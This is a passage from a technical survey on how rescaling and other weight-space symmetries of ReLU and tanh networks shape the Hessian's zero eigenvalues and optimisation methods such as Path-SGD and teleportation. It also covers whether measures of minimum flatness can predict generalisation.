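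For the tanh neuron, the blocks are easy to work out. Differentiating twice gives SHS = H, so all the mixed second derivatives between the flipped neuron's weights and the other weights are zero. Within the zero neuron's own block, the only nonzero second derivatives are those with respect to w and a together. They form the vector

q = Σ r_k x_k,

because tanh has slope 1 at zero. The block's eigenvalues are ‖q‖, −‖q‖ and, d − 1 times, 0. Unless q happens to be zero, the point is a saddle, even if the smaller network was at a minimum. This is why the origin was a saddle in the earlier tanh example, where q = −1.

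The same argument applies to swapping two neurons, whatever the activation. When two neurons have identical weights, swapping them leaves the weights unchanged, and both receive identical gradients, so gradient descent cannot separate them. The argument does not extend to joint flips of ReLU neurons, which preserve the function only on part of the weight space.

### How many near-zero eigenvalues rescaling explains

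In trained networks, rescaling accounts for a small share of the eigenvalues near zero. Kühn and Rosenow trained a ReLU network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 neurons each, ten outputs and no biases, which makes 410,880 weights. Its 256 hidden neurons give 256 exact rescaling directions, or 0.06% of the number of weights.

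Kühn and Rosenow's proposal starts from a network with a linear activation, which has many extra invariances because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers doesn't change its function. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, such a network has 460 weights, but its function depends only on a 3 × 20 matrix with 60 entries. The other 400 dimensions are flat at a stationary point. Kühn and Rosenow then gradually bend the activation, giving it slope 1 for positive z and 1 − ε for negative z, so that it is linear at ε = 0 and ReLU at ε = 1. They generate the targets from the network itself, so its weights are a global minimum for every ε.

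The 20 rescaling directions keep an eigenvalue of exactly zero as ε increases. The other 380 eigenvalues that start at zero rise in proportion to ε² when ε is small. The Hessian equals the Gauss–Newton matrix when the fit is exact, so the curvature in a direction is the average square of the outputs' slope in that direction. In these 380 directions, the slope is zero at ε = 0 and grows in proportion to ε, so its square grows in proportion to ε².

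Because this activation equals (1 − ε/2)z + (ε/2)|z|, and the inputs in the experiment follow a distribution that is symmetric about zero, the Hessian also has an exact formula:

H = (1 − ε/2)² H_linear + (ε/2)² H_absolute.

The two matrices on the right are the Hessians for a linear activation and for the absolute value. At ε = 1 both coefficients are ¼, so the formula alone does not explain why the lifted eigenvalues remain small in a ReLU network. The evidence that they do is empirical. In the 460-weight ReLU network, a small gap separated the 63 largest eigenvalues from the rest. Sixty of the 63 correspond to the curved directions of the linear network. The other three arise because ReLU outputs are never negative, which gives the outputs' gradients a nonzero average.

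For the CIFAR-10 network, Kühn and Rosenow compared the Hessian's eigenvectors with the flat directions of a linear network that had the same weights. They first rescaled the images so that 100 input directions, which held 90% of the variance, dominated the rest. The loss does not change if all ten outputs shift by the same amount, which leaves nine effective outputs. The linear network should therefore have 100 × 9 = 900 directions with appreciable curvature and 409,980 without.

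All but nine of the ReLU network's 900 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues lay almost entirely outside the linear network's flat directions. The eigenvectors after those 900 lay almost entirely inside them. Computing all 410,880 eigenvectors was not feasible, but the first 5,000 covered about 95% of the linear network's 900 curved directions, so the rest could cover only about 5%. Without rescaled images, the first 5,000 covered 88%, and the boundary at 900 was no longer sharp.

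The result for the largest eigenvalues is strong evidence, because the flat directions fill 99.8% of the weight space and a random vector would lie almost entirely within them. For the same reason, the small eigenvalues' agreement with the flat directions is weak evidence on its own. Only 32,768 of the linear network's flat directions come from inserting a matrix between layers. Another 350,336 are changes to the first layer that don't affect the later layers' output, since 128 hidden neurons feed only nine effective outputs. A further 26,748 change the function only along input directions in which the images hardly vary. So "approximate symmetry" here includes much more than approximate versions of rescaling.

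### Zero eigenvalues from neurons that are off

Some of the additional eigenvalues are exactly zero, and ReLU can be the cause. Arjevani analyses a network small enough to list all the zero eigenvalues. It classifies inputs by which of two Gaussian clusters, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), they come from. The network has two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons, two outputs and no biases, which gives it eight weights. At the minimum Arjevani examines, the Hessian has four zero eigenvalues, all of which come from invariances. Two come from rescaling and two from shifting both outputs equally.

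Adding a second hidden layer of two neurons raises the number of weights to 12 and the number of zero eigenvalues to eight. Four come from rescaling and two from shifting the outputs. The other two correspond to two negative weights between the hidden layers. On every input where one of these weights receives a nonzero signal, the neuron it leads to is off, so a small change to the weight does not change the network's output.

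In larger examples, the share of zero eigenvalues that comes from rescaling shrinks toward zero. Arjevani also studies a network with d inputs, two hidden layers of d neurons, biases and one output, whose target is the sum of the positive parts of the inputs. At one family of global minima, the Hessian has at least d(d + 2) zero eigenvalues, of which 2d come from rescaling. With d = 100, at least 10,200 of the 20,301 eigenvalues are zero, and 200 of those come from rescaling. At these minima, the second hidden layer has positive weights and therefore acts linearly, so many combinations of its weights and the output weights give the same function.

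These zeros appear in the expected loss over the whole distribution, so they do not depend on having few data points. Arjevani traces them, and the clusters of repeated eigenvalues above zero, to symmetries that the network's derivatives share with the data. In the example with two clusters, swapping the two input coordinates leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so the Hessian at the minimum is unchanged by swapping the matching coordinates of a change in the first layer's weights. This swap is neither a rescaling nor a reordering of neurons. Small departures from such symmetries split the repeated eigenvalues into clusters. Arjevani's explanation and that of Kühn and Rosenow each compare the network with a more symmetric one nearby, though each uses a different one. Neither explanation relies on rescaling to account for most of the zeros.

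A two-layer ReLU network can also have zero Hessian eigenvalues because of inactive neurons. Suppose the inputs that activate a neuron span r dimensions, and the neuron is strictly off for all other data points. A small change to w perpendicular to the activating inputs doesn't change the neuron's output on them, and the neuron stays off for the rest. The loss is therefore constant along d − r directions u. Unlike v, these directions do not depend on the current weights, so the loss is constant along straight lines parallel to u at all nearby settings, and Hu = 0 whether or not the gradient is zero.

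Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured how common such straight directions are. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and looked for weight changes that preserved the outputs on 10,000 training images. They counted changes hidden by inactive neurons, changes that have no effect on any input a layer receives, and changes whose effects do not pass through the later layers. In three networks with 64 neurons per hidden layer and a training error of at most 0.1%, these directions made up 94.3–94.7% of all the directions in which the outputs had zero slope. Rescaling added about 5%, leaving 0.18–1.23% unexplained.

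At the end of training, the networks had 4,088 straight directions on average. These accounted for practically all the Hessian eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻¹⁴ in size, but for only 95.2% of those of the Gauss–Newton matrix. The second-order identity suggests that the difference comes from the rescaling directions, which would count as flat for the Gauss–Newton matrix but narrowly miss the cutoff for the Hessian. The Gauss–Newton matrix sends each rescaling direction v to zero at any weight setting, whereas Hv consists of entries of the gradient, which is never exactly zero when training stops. The missing 4.8% is about 200 directions, which is close to the number of hidden neurons in each network, 192.

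Straight directions depend somewhat on the data. In networks with 128 neurons per hidden layer, 93.8–99.0% of the directions found in the hidden layers remained when Lanzillotta and Hofmann added another 10,000 images. Straight directions also became much more common in wider networks, rising from 6.7% of the weight dimensions in the second hidden layer with 32 neurons per layer to 87.9% with 256. Rescaling directions make up a smaller share of the weight dimensions as networks widen, because doubling the width doubles their number but roughly quadruples the number of weights between two hidden layers.

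## How rescaling changes the gradient and the curvature

In the one-neuron example, two weight settings with the same function had sharpness 2 and 100.01. Both values follow from a general law that relates the gradient and Hessian at one member of a rescaling family to those at any other. The law comes from the same equation as the flat directions, L(cw, a/c) = L(w, a) for every c above 0. We differentiated this equation with respect to c to get the slope and curvature along the family, and we now differentiate it with respect to the weights, holding c fixed, to get the law.

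### The transformation law

On the left-hand side, the chain rule brings out a factor c for the input weights and 1/c for the output weight:

c ∇_w L(cw, a/c) = ∇_w L(w, a),

(1/c) ∂_a L(cw, a/c) = ∂_a L(w, a).

Rescaling divides the input-weight gradient by c and multiplies the output-weight gradient by c. Differentiating again applies the same factors a second time, so H_ww becomes c⁻²H_ww, H_aa becomes c²H_aa, and H_wa stays the same because its two factors cancel. In the one-neuron example, going from w = 1 to w = 10 divides one diagonal entry of the Hessian by 100, multiplies the other by 100, and leaves the off-diagonal entries at 1.

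Let θ stand for all the weights, and let D be the diagonal matrix that carries out the rescaling, with entries c for the neuron's input weights, 1/c for its output weight and 1 for everything else. Then

∇L(Dθ) = D⁻¹∇L(θ) and H(Dθ) = D⁻¹H(θ)D⁻¹.

This holds wherever the derivatives exist, not only at stationary points. D can also rescale several neurons at once, each with its own c. If the activation is ReLU raised to the power p, the output weight becomes a/c^p, and the three blocks scale as c⁻², c^(p−1) and c^(2p).

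### The signs of the eigenvalues stay the same

Rescaling changes the sizes of the Hessian's eigenvalues, but not how many are positive, negative or zero. For any vector u, the law gives

u·H(Dθ)u = (D⁻¹u)·H(θ)(D⁻¹u),

so the curvature along u at the new point has the same sign as the curvature along D⁻¹u at the old one. The number of positive eigenvalues is the largest dimension of a space of directions that all have positive curvature. D carries any such space at the old point to one of equal dimension at the new point, and D⁻¹ carries it back, so the largest dimension is the same at both. The same goes for negative eigenvalues, and the zeros make up the remainder. This is Sylvester's law of inertia.

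A smooth stationary point therefore keeps its second-order type throughout its rescaling family. If the Hessian has three negative eigenvalues at one point in the family, it has three at every point. Minima remain minima even when zero eigenvalues leave the type undecided. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Ganev and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any invariance of the loss.

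The size of a negative eigenvalue, like the sharpness, depends on an arbitrary choice of scaling. Suppose a network has one ReLU neuron with w = (1, 0) and a = 0, and the data are x = (1, 1) with target 1 and x = (1, −1) with target −1. The network outputs zero on both points, the errors cancel in ∂_a L, and the gradient is zero. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 3.24, 0 and −1.24. Rescaling with c = 10 changes them to 200.02, 0 and −0.02. The point is still a saddle with one negative eigenvalue, but an analyst who treats eigenvalues smaller than 0.05 in absolute value as numerical noise would miss the negative one.

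The gradient and Hessian transform similarly under sign flips and reorderings, with an orthogonal matrix P in place of D: ∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ) and H(Pθ) = PH(θ)Pᵀ. Sign flips and reorderings therefore preserve the gradient's length and the Hessian's eigenvalues. Gradient descent started from a flipped or reordered copy follows the original path multiplied by P. Gradient descent started from a rescaled copy generally doesn't follow a rescaled version of the original path, and it generally reaches a different function.

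### The flattest member of a rescaling family

For one neuron, let A be the trace of H_ww and let B be H_aa. At factor c, the neuron contributes A/c² + Bc² to the trace of the Hessian. For a ReLU network with the squared loss, away from the kinks,

A = a² Σ ‖x_k‖² and B = Σ (w·x_k)²,

with both sums running over the data points that activate the neuron. Neither can be negative. Completing the square gives

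A/c² + Bc² = (√A/c − c√B)² + 2√(AB).

If A and B are positive, the smallest value is 2√(AB), at c = (A/B)^(1/4). Rescaling can raise the trace without limit but cannot lower it below this value. Each neuron's c affects only that neuron's contribution to the trace, so we can minimise the whole trace one neuron at a time. The largest eigenvalue at a minimum of the loss also has a positive lower bound, because it is at least the trace divided by the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

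The flattest member is usually not the balanced one. For example, a neuron with w = (1, 0) and a = 1 exactly fits a single data point x = (1, 1) with target 1, and it is balanced because ‖w‖ = |a| = 1. Here A = 2 and B = 1, so the trace is 3. Rescaling by c = 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, gives w = (1.19, 0) and a = 0.84 and lowers the trace to its minimum of 2√2, or about 2.83. With one data point the Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the sharpness equals the trace in both cases.

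The two differ because balance compares the sizes of the weights, while the trace also depends on the data. With one data point, A equals B when |a| ‖x‖ = |w·x|, which means |a| = ‖w‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between w and x. In this example the angle is 45 degrees. The balanced neuron is the flattest only if w points along x, as it always does when the input is one-dimensional.

With many inputs the gap becomes large. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) derives the smallest trace for networks that fit their data exactly, when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. For ReLU, with the neurons first rescaled to ‖w_i‖ = 1 and the loss averaged over the data, this trace is √d Σ|a_i|, up to constant and logarithmic factors. A rough calculation explains the factor √d. About half the inputs activate a given neuron, so A is about a²d/2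 and B is about ½, which makes 2√(AB) about |a|√d.

By the same calculation, the trace is smallest when ‖w‖ is about √d times the size of the output weight. With 100 inputs, ‖w‖ is about ten times the size of the output weight in the flattest neuron, and a balanced neuron has about five times the smallest possible trace. The smallest trace is the same for the whole rescaling family, so Vardhan and colleagues use it to study whether flat minima generalise.

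### What rescaling can do for the condition number

The condition number of the Hessian at a minimum is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest positive one. Gradient descent uses one step size for every direction. The largest eigenvalue limits that step size, and progress is slowest along the eigenvector with the smallest positive eigenvalue, so the number of steps needed close to a minimum grows roughly in proportion to the condition number.

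Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, describe rescaling as diagonal preconditioning, which means stretching and squeezing the weight axes to make the curvatures more equal. For example, if the Hessian block for one input-weight direction and the output weight has rows (100, 0) and (0, 1), its condition number is 100. Rescaling with c = 3.16 divides the first curvature by 10 and multiplies the second by 10, so both become 10 and the condition number falls to 1.

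Now suppose the rows are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). The eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the condition number is 19. Rescaling changes the rows to (c⁻², 0.9) and (0.9, c²). The determinant stays at 0.19, while the trace rises above 2 for any c other than 1, so the eigenvalues move further apart. Stretching the axes does not lower the condition number here because the steep and shallow directions lie diagonally between the axes.

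For a whole layer, the curvature along a unit vector with input-weight part u and output-weight part v is

c⁻² u·H_ww u + 2 u·H_wa v + c² v·H_aa v.

The middle term comes from the off-diagonal block and does not contain c. Sareen and colleagues point out that rescaling has little effect if this term dominates the largest and smallest eigenvalues. It also does not improve the condition number if both eigenvalues come from the same block, since both then change by the same factor. For example, if one input coordinate varies ten times as much as another, the curvatures of the matching input weights can differ by a factor of 100, whatever the value of c. Rescaling improves the condition number most when one extreme eigenvalue belongs to the input weights and the other to the output weights.

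Sareen and colleagues also measured how closely Hessian eigenvectors line up with the weight axes in a convolutional network and two small transformers. An eigenvector pointing in a random direction would effectively involve about a third of the weights. The 1,000 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues involved fewer, especially those at the very top. This is encouraging for methods that give every weight its own scale, but it is weaker evidence for rescaling, which applies the same factor to all of a neuron's input weights.

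The flattest member of a family may also have a worse condition number than the balanced one. Add a second data point, x = (1, −1) with target 1, to the earlier example with w = (1, 0) and a = 1. The neuron fits both points, and the nonzero eigenvalues at factor c are 2/c² and 2/c² + 2c². Their ratio is 1 + c⁴, which is 2 at the balanced point and 3 at the flattest, again at c = 1.19. As c shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches 1, but both eigenvalues grow without limit. The ReLU kinks also move closer to w, so the Hessian describes the loss over a smaller and smaller region.

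### Path-SGD: making the update independent of scale

The transformation law also explains why gradient descent depends on which member of a rescaling family it starts from. When rescaling makes a weight ten times larger, its gradient becomes ten times smaller, so the relative change in the weight at the same step size is a hundred times smaller.

In the original example, with one data point at x = 1 and target 1, the weights w = 1 and a = 0.5 give an output of 0.5 and a loss of 0.125. A gradient step with step size 0.1 moves the output to 0.56 and lowers the loss to 0.095. The rescaled weights w = 10 and a = 0.05 give the same function, but a gradient step from them with the same step size moves the output to 5.5 and raises the loss to 10.1.

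Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) showed the effect in *Path-SGD*, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 ReLU neurons. They drew 2,000 neurons at random and rescaled each by a random factor, typically around ten. The rescaled network computed the same function, but stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of data at each step, trained it far worse. So did AdaGrad, which adapts the step size of each weight to its past gradients. In many cases the errors were too large to fit on the plots. Gradient flow keeps each neuron's imbalance constant, so ordinary training does little to correct bad initial scaling.

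Their remedy measures the length of a step by how much it changes the products of weights along paths from input to output. Rescaling does not change these products. In a two-layer network with one output, the products for neuron i are the entries of a_i w_i. Finding the exact steepest step is hard, so Path-SGD treats each weight as if the others were fixed. For the version used in the experiments, this gives

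w_i ← w_i − η ∇_{w_i}L / a_i²,

a_i ← a_i − η ∂_{a_i}L / ‖w_i‖²,

where η is the step size. After rescaling, the input-weight gradient is c times smaller and a_i² is c² times smaller, so the step in w_i is c times larger, just like w_i itself. The step in a_i is c times smaller, like a_i. The new weights are therefore a rescaled copy of the ones the method would have reached from the original start. In the numerical example, a step of size 0.1 moves the output from 0.5 to 0.605 from either starting point.

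Path-SGD's extra computation is about that of processing one more data point per batch. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Path-SGD gave identical training curves from balanced and unbalanced starts, as the proof of invariance implies. Even from balanced starts, it often reached a given loss sooner than SGD and AdaGrad, and its final test error was sometimes considerably lower, though SGD did slightly better on CIFAR-100. These advantages are an empirical finding about these networks, since invariance alone does not make a method fast. The update is undefined for a neuron with a_i = 0, because it divides by a_i².

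A later method keeps ordinary gradient descent and chooses a better member of the family to run it from. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, select the rescaling that brings a matrix called a kernel, defined on the path products, as close as possible to a chosen reference. For one two-layer neuron, the relevant matrix is easy to derive. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product aw, a small gradient step changes this product by

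−η(a²I + wwᵀ)g,

where I is the identity matrix. Rescaling changes the matrix in brackets to (a²/c²)I + c²wwᵀ, so c controls how unevenly the step treats different directions. In the example with two data points, its eigenvalues have the same ratio, 1 + c⁴, as those of the Hessian. Lebeurrier and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for choosing the factors and analyse how its result depends on the architecture and the scale of the random starting weights. Their experiments illustrate a potential to speed up training.

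### Teleportation: moving to a steeper point

Another way to use the invariances during training is to jump to a point with the same loss and a larger gradient. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, call this teleportation. At a few scheduled moments, the algorithm searches among loss-preserving transformations for one that increases the length of the gradient, applies it, and resumes gradient descent. Sign flips and reorderings don't help because they leave the gradient's length unchanged.

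*Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) bases the argument for teleportation on the descent lemma. If K bounds the curvature and the step size α is at most 1/K, one gradient step lowers the loss by at least (α/2)‖∇L‖². A larger gradient therefore guarantees a larger drop for at least the next step. But K must also bound the curvature at the new point, and rescaling changes both the gradient and the curvature. In the example above, moving from w = 1 to w = 10 raises ‖∇L‖² from 0.31 to 25, but the next step with α = 0.1 makes the loss 80 times larger. The curvature at the new point is about 100, so the lemma only covers step sizes up to about 0.01.

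For rescaling, the search has no best answer. At factor c, the neuron's squared gradient length is

c⁻²‖∇_w L‖² + c²(∂_a L)².

This has the same form as the trace, with a minimum but no maximum. If we choose the best step size at each c, using the second-order approximation to the loss, the drop in loss from one step approaches (∂_a L)²/(2B) as c grows, even though the gradient keeps growing. This limit is the drop from adjusting the output weight alone, because a very large c effectively freezes the input weights.

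Teleportation is also related to Newton's method, which corrects each step for the curvature in every direction. Where the gradient is longest among nearby points with the same loss, it is an eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent and Newton's method move in the same direction. Rescaling alone cannot find such a point, because the gradient has no maximum length along the family. Zhao and colleagues treat the link as intuition and note that the best transformation can be unbounded and that the available transformations usually do not reach every point with the same loss.

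In practice, they take about ten gradient ascent steps to increase the gradient's length, then stop. For networks, they also use a larger set of transformations than rescaling alone. With an invertible activation such as leaky ReLU, they multiply a layer's hidden outputs by an invertible matrix and solve for the weights that produce the new outputs on the current batch. These transformations preserve the loss on that batch but can change the network's output on other inputs, so the experiments do not isolate the benefit of rescaling.

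On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues trained a leaky ReLU network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and teleported on four batches just after the first pass through the data. With SGD, the training loss fell much faster than without teleportation, but the validation loss, measured on held-out images, improved little. With AdaGrad, the validation loss got worse. Teleporting before training was the least effective timing they tried. A teleportation takes the same order of computation as a gradient step, but with larger constants, so it dominates the running time if done often. *Teleportation With Null Space Gradient Projection for Optimization Acceleration* (2025) identifies the inverse operations as the bottleneck. It replaces them with a projection onto weight changes that do not affect a layer's output, and extends the tests to momentum, Adam, larger image sets and a language dataset.

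In *Level Set Teleportation*, Mishkin, Bietti and Gower (2024) search among all points whose loss is no higher than the current loss, rather than only those reachable through known invariances. Their solver alternates between increasing the gradient's length and correcting the loss, and needs only Hessian-vector products. They prove that, without an adaptive step size, teleportation cannot improve the worst-case convergence rate of gradient descent on strongly convex functions, whose curvature has a positive lower bound. They also prove a faster rate for convex functions whose Hessian changes in a controlled way, with most of the benefit near the end of training. Neither result covers the loss of a ReLU network, which is not convex.

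Their experiments used ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on 120 problems: 20 classification datasets, each with six strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Every optimiser they tried solved more problems with teleportation than without. The advantage shrank as the weight decay weakened, which fits with the missing maximum, since without a penalty a ReLU network's weights can go to infinity at constant loss. These comparisons were measured in training steps and excluded the computation needed to find each teleportation point, so they show that steeper points can be useful but not that searching for them saves time.

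### Estimating curvature from one gradient

Sign flips and reorderings can help estimate the Hessian. *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (Artemev, Xia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the law ∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ), where P flips the signs of weights or reorders them. Once the gradient has been computed at θ, this law gives the gradient at every flipped or reordered copy of the weights without further passes through the data. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights change, so the gradients at these copies provide some information about it.

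Let θ* be the average of all the copies, g the gradient at θ, and g* and H* the gradient and Hessian at θ*. If the loss is roughly quadratic over the whole region, then

g − g* ≈ H*(θ − θ*),

and the same holds for every copy. Multiplying each side by its own transpose and averaging over the copies gives S_g ≈ H* S_θ H*, where S_g and S_θ are the averages of (g − g*)(g − g*)ᵀ and (θ − θ*)(θ − θ*)ᵀ. Artemev and colleagues then treat S_θ as a multiple of the identity, which leaves H* proportional to the square root of S_g. Averaging forces S_g into a simple pattern with few free numbers, so it is cheap to store and invert.

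If the resulting optimiser, Symo, uses reorderings and sign flips in every other layer and ignores curvature between different weight matrices, its update for a weight matrix with gradient G is proportional to G(GᵀG)^(−1/2), or to the same expression with the roles of rows and columns exchanged. This keeps the gradient's singular vectors but makes all its nonzero singular values equal. Up to scale, Muon and a simplified form of Shampoo use the same update, though other researchers developed them without reference to these invariances.

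Artemev and colleagues tested the approximation on a four-layer tanh network with 19,850 weights by comparing predicted and actual changes in the gradient. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.1 to 0.2 in random directions, against about 0.007 for unrelated vectors, and was consistently higher along the gradient. In training, Symo and Muon gave almost identical results on an MNIST task and on a text model with about 10 million weights. Both beat Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight.

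Two of their findings suggest that the derivation does not fully explain this success. First, the exact Hessian at θ*, which the method is meant to approximate, predicted the gradient changes very poorly, with a similarity near zero. Averaging over sign flips sets the affected weights of θ* to zero, so θ* can be far from the trained network. Second, Symo still matched Muon with ReLU and GELU, even though flipping the signs of a single neuron's weights changes the function with these activations. Artemev and colleagues say that the accuracy of the quadratic approximation remains unclear, and they do not prove that their matrix shares eigenvectors with the true Hessian.

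The same averaging would not work for rescaling, because a network's rescaled copies can be arbitrarily far from the origin, with arbitrarily large gradients, and there is no uniform average over them. The flipped and reordered copies are finite in number and all lie at the same distance from the origin.

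## Comparing the flatness of two minima

Two minima can differ in sharpness, measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, even when both networks compute the same function, as at (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) in the one-neuron example. A flatter minimum therefore does not by itself show that a network generalises better, meaning that it makes smaller errors on new data. There is still some reason to expect a link between flatness and generalisation. In the 1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that rounding the weights at a flat minimum hardly changes the loss, so a short description of the weights is enough, and functions with short descriptions tend to overfit less. Later experiments often found the predicted correlation.

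### Three definitions of flatness

Dinh and colleagues showed that, for ReLU networks, rescaling undermines three definitions of flatness that researchers were using in 2017.

One definition measures the flatness of a minimum by the volume of a region around it. The region contains all the weight settings that a continuous path from the minimum can reach while the loss stays less than ε above its value at the minimum. In the one-neuron example with small ε, this region is the strip between the curves aw = 1 − δ and aw = 1 + δ, where δ = √(2ε). At a given w the strip is 2δ/w wide, so its area is the integral of 2δ/w over all positive w, which is infinite.

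If flatness is measured by the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is nearly constant, every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero is infinitely flat, so this measure cannot rank them. Take a small box around such a minimum in which the loss is nearly constant. Rescaling all m neurons by c leaves the loss unchanged but multiplies the volume of the box by c^(md − m), which grows without limit as c increases if the input dimension d is greater than 1. If d = 1, the volume stays the same, but infinitely many rescaled boxes fit into the region without overlapping.

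The second definition uses the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or its trace, and rescaling can make either arbitrarily large. Counting the large eigenvalues instead has the same problem. If the Hessian at a minimum has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smaller of the two layers has s weights, Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling can push at least r − s eigenvalues above any chosen value. With 100 neurons, 10 inputs, one output and 500 data points, s is 100 and r can be 500, so rescaling can push at least 400 eigenvalues above that value.

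The third definition, which Keskar and colleagues introduced, looks for the highest loss within a distance ε of the minimum θ:

(max L(θ′) − L(θ)) / (1 + L(θ)).

Rescaling can make the highest loss within a ball of radius ε around a minimum large. Shrinking the input weights until their combined norm is ε, and enlarging the output weights to match, moves the minimum to a point whose ball includes a setting with all input weights equal to zero. At that setting the network outputs zero for every input, so the highest loss in the ball is at least the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for a variant that takes the highest loss over only a random subspace of directions.

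Changing the variables that describe the weights gives even more freedom to alter the flatness of a minimum without changing the function. Weight normalisation, a common training technique, writes w = s v/‖v‖, where the number s sets the length of w. The length of v then has no effect on the function, but increasing it makes the loss arbitrarily flat in v.

### What the theorems refute

The theorems show that raw sharpness alone cannot explain generalisation. Rescaling can make any ReLU network that generalises well arbitrarily sharp without changing the function it computes, so a sharp minimum can still generalise well. The results are weaker for flat minima, because the Hessian trace has a positive lower bound within most rescaling families, which limits how much rescaling can flatten a network that generalises badly.

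Flatness may still correlate with generalization among the minima that training finds, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge evidence that it does. Training usually starts from weights of moderate size, and gradient flow preserves each neuron's imbalance, so it doesn't tend to end at a copy rescaled by a factor of a thousand.

Raw sharpness is still relevant to questions about training, because rescaled copies of a network train differently. Dinh and colleagues prove in one theorem that rescaling changes both the sharpness and the gradient. Training follows the gradient, so a quantity can depend on scale and still be meaningful. Generalisation, however, depends only on the function, which all the copies share, so explaining it requires a measure that takes the same value on all of them.

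### Measures that ignore rescaling

To compare the proposed remedies, take two data points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both with target 4, and three networks that fit them exactly:

- P: 2 ReLU(2x₁) + 2 ReLU(−2x₁)
- Q: ReLU(4x₁) + 2 ReLU(−2x₁)
- R: ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(−2x₁ − 2x₂)

Q is P with its first neuron rescaled by 2, so both compute 4|x₁|. R computes a different function, 2|x₁ + x₂|. The trace of the Hessian is 24 for P, 30 for Q and 36 for R.

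The simplest remedy is to pick one member of each rescaling family and measure the trace there. At the flattest member, the trace is Σ 2√(A_iB_i), where A_i and B_i are again the input-weight and output-weight parts of neuron i's trace. At the balanced member, it is

Σ (A_i‖w_i‖/|a_i| + B_i|a_i|/‖w_i‖).

Another remedy is to multiply the curvature by the squared size of the weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, do this one layer at a time. For a hidden layer with input weights W, one of their measures is ‖W‖² times the trace of the Hessian block for W. If rescaling multiplies every neuron's input weights by the same factor c, ‖W‖² grows by c² and the trace shrinks by c², so the measure stays the same. If the factor differs between neurons, these changes no longer cancel.

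Petzka and colleagues therefore also define a measure for each neuron, w_i·H_i w_i, where H_i is the Hessian block for that neuron's input weights. Rescaling does not change this measure. For a ReLU network that fits its data exactly under the squared loss, it equals Σ (a_i ReLU(w_i·x_k))², the sum of the neuron's squared contributions to the outputs. The measure is therefore Σ y_k² for any one-neuron network that fits the data exactly, whichever function the network computes.

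Yi, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks*, measure curvature with respect to path products, which rescaling leaves unchanged and which Path-SGD also uses. In a deep network they use an independent subset of these products. When a two-layer network with one output fits its data exactly, the trace of the Hessian in these variables is the sum of ‖x_k‖² over all pairs of a neuron and a data point that activates it. This trace depends on which neurons each data point activates, but not on the size of their weights.

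The last remedy treats each rescaling family as a single point in a smaller space, called the quotient space, and measures curvature there. Discarding the flat direction alone would still leave the one-neuron example with curvatures of 2 and 100.01 at its two points. Curvature is the change in slope per unit of distance, so the quotient space also needs a definition of distance, called a metric, that does not change under rescaling.

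Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, develops the theory for any fixed metric. In the experiments, each neuron takes the form α ReLU(u·x), where u = w/‖w‖ has length one and α = a‖w‖. If we measure changes in α and u by their ordinary lengths, the trace at an exact fit is

Σ [(u_i·x_k)² + α_i²(‖x_k‖² − (u_i·x_k)²)],

with the sum running over pairs where data point k activates neuron i.

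| Measure | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Hessian trace | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| Trace at the flattest member | 22.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Trace at the balanced member | 24 | 24 | 22.6 |
| Layer trace times squared layer norm | 128 | 200 | 64 |
| Sum of the single-neuron measures | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Trace in path products | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trace on the quotient space | 34 | 34 | 4 |

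P and Q have the same value on every measure except the two raw ones and the layer-wise one. By three of the remaining measures, R is exactly as flat as P, but it is slightly flatter by the balanced trace and more than eight times flatter by the quotient trace. R is so much flatter on the quotient space because its input weights point along the data, so turning them slightly does not change the outputs to first order. Since these measures give different results, removing the effect of scale does not settle which of two functions is flatter. The two data points also do not show which function would do better on new inputs.

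### Choosing a metric from the network's outputs

Dong and Cheng measure the length of a weight change by the root mean square of the first-order change it causes in the network's outputs on the training data. They call the curvature of the loss in this metric the effective Hessian. Flatness along a rescaling family then counts as false flatness, while small eigenvalues of the effective Hessian count as intrinsic flatness.

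A drawback of this choice is that it makes all exact fits to the data equally flat when the loss is half the mean squared error. At an exact fit, the second derivative of the loss along a weight change equals the squared length of that change in Dong and Cheng's metric, so every eigenvalue of the effective Hessian is 1. The eigenvalues can differ only when some errors remain.

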